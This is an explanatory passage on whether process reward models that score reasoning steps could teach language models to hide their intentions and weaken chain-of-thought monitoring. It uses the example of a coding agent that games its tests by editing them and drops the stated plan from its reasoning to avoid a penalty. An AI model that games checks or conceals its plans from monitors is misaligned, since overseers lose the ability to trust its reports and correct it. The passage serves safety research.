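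Evidence that models learn to hide penalized intentions doesn't transfer directly to a PRM that checks mathematics. A coding agent that is penalized for writing "I'll edit the tests so that they pass" can avoid the penalty by leaving the sentence out and editing the tests anyway. In the solution from OpenAI's dataset that factored 200,000 incorrectly, deleting the faulty line wouldn't help much. The policy still needs the factors to solve the problem, so the most direct way to a better score is to factor the number correctly.

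A PRM can still make reasoning less revealing. In the rectangle problem, a policy might avoid a low score by leaving out its wrong guess of 4 and 12 and presenting only the sides 6 and 8. Every remaining line would be valid, but a reader could no longer see how the policy had found the answer. This matters little in a geometry exercise, but it would matter more if the policy had left out a plan to edit the tests.

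Step labels can also cover more than validity. OpenAI instructed labelers to mark a step negative if it was not reasonable and appropriate in context, even if it contained no mathematical error. A labeler following those instructions would presumably reject the agent's sentence about editing the tests. A PRM trained on such labels would penalize stated intentions, so the objection would apply in full.

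Using the scores for best-of-N or guided search doesn't change the policy's weights, so it doesn't train the policy to hide anything. If a developer later trains a model on the selected solutions, as with the filtered data that Anthropic listed as an exception, that training could teach the model to hide things.

A developer could also reward only the model's final argument and leave the reasoning before it unscored. DeepSeek's proof verifier would suit this approach because it grades finished proofs. The separation would be imperfect because the same weights produce both texts, so training one can affect the other. Redwood Research suspects that this spillover has shaped the reasoning of Anthropic's models more than the accidental exposures have.

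Removing step rewards doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that models trained heavily on outcomes may drift away from legible English. A strict ban on rewarding the chain of thought would also have excluded the language reward that made R1 easier to read.

Korbak and colleagues do not propose such a rule. They think process supervision might make models reason more safely and help on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They leave open which kinds of training pressure seriously damage monitorability and how much of each is tolerable. The published experiments with PRM rewards can't answer these questions because they measured accuracy and sometimes the soundness of the steps, but not how well a monitor could still detect misbehavior.
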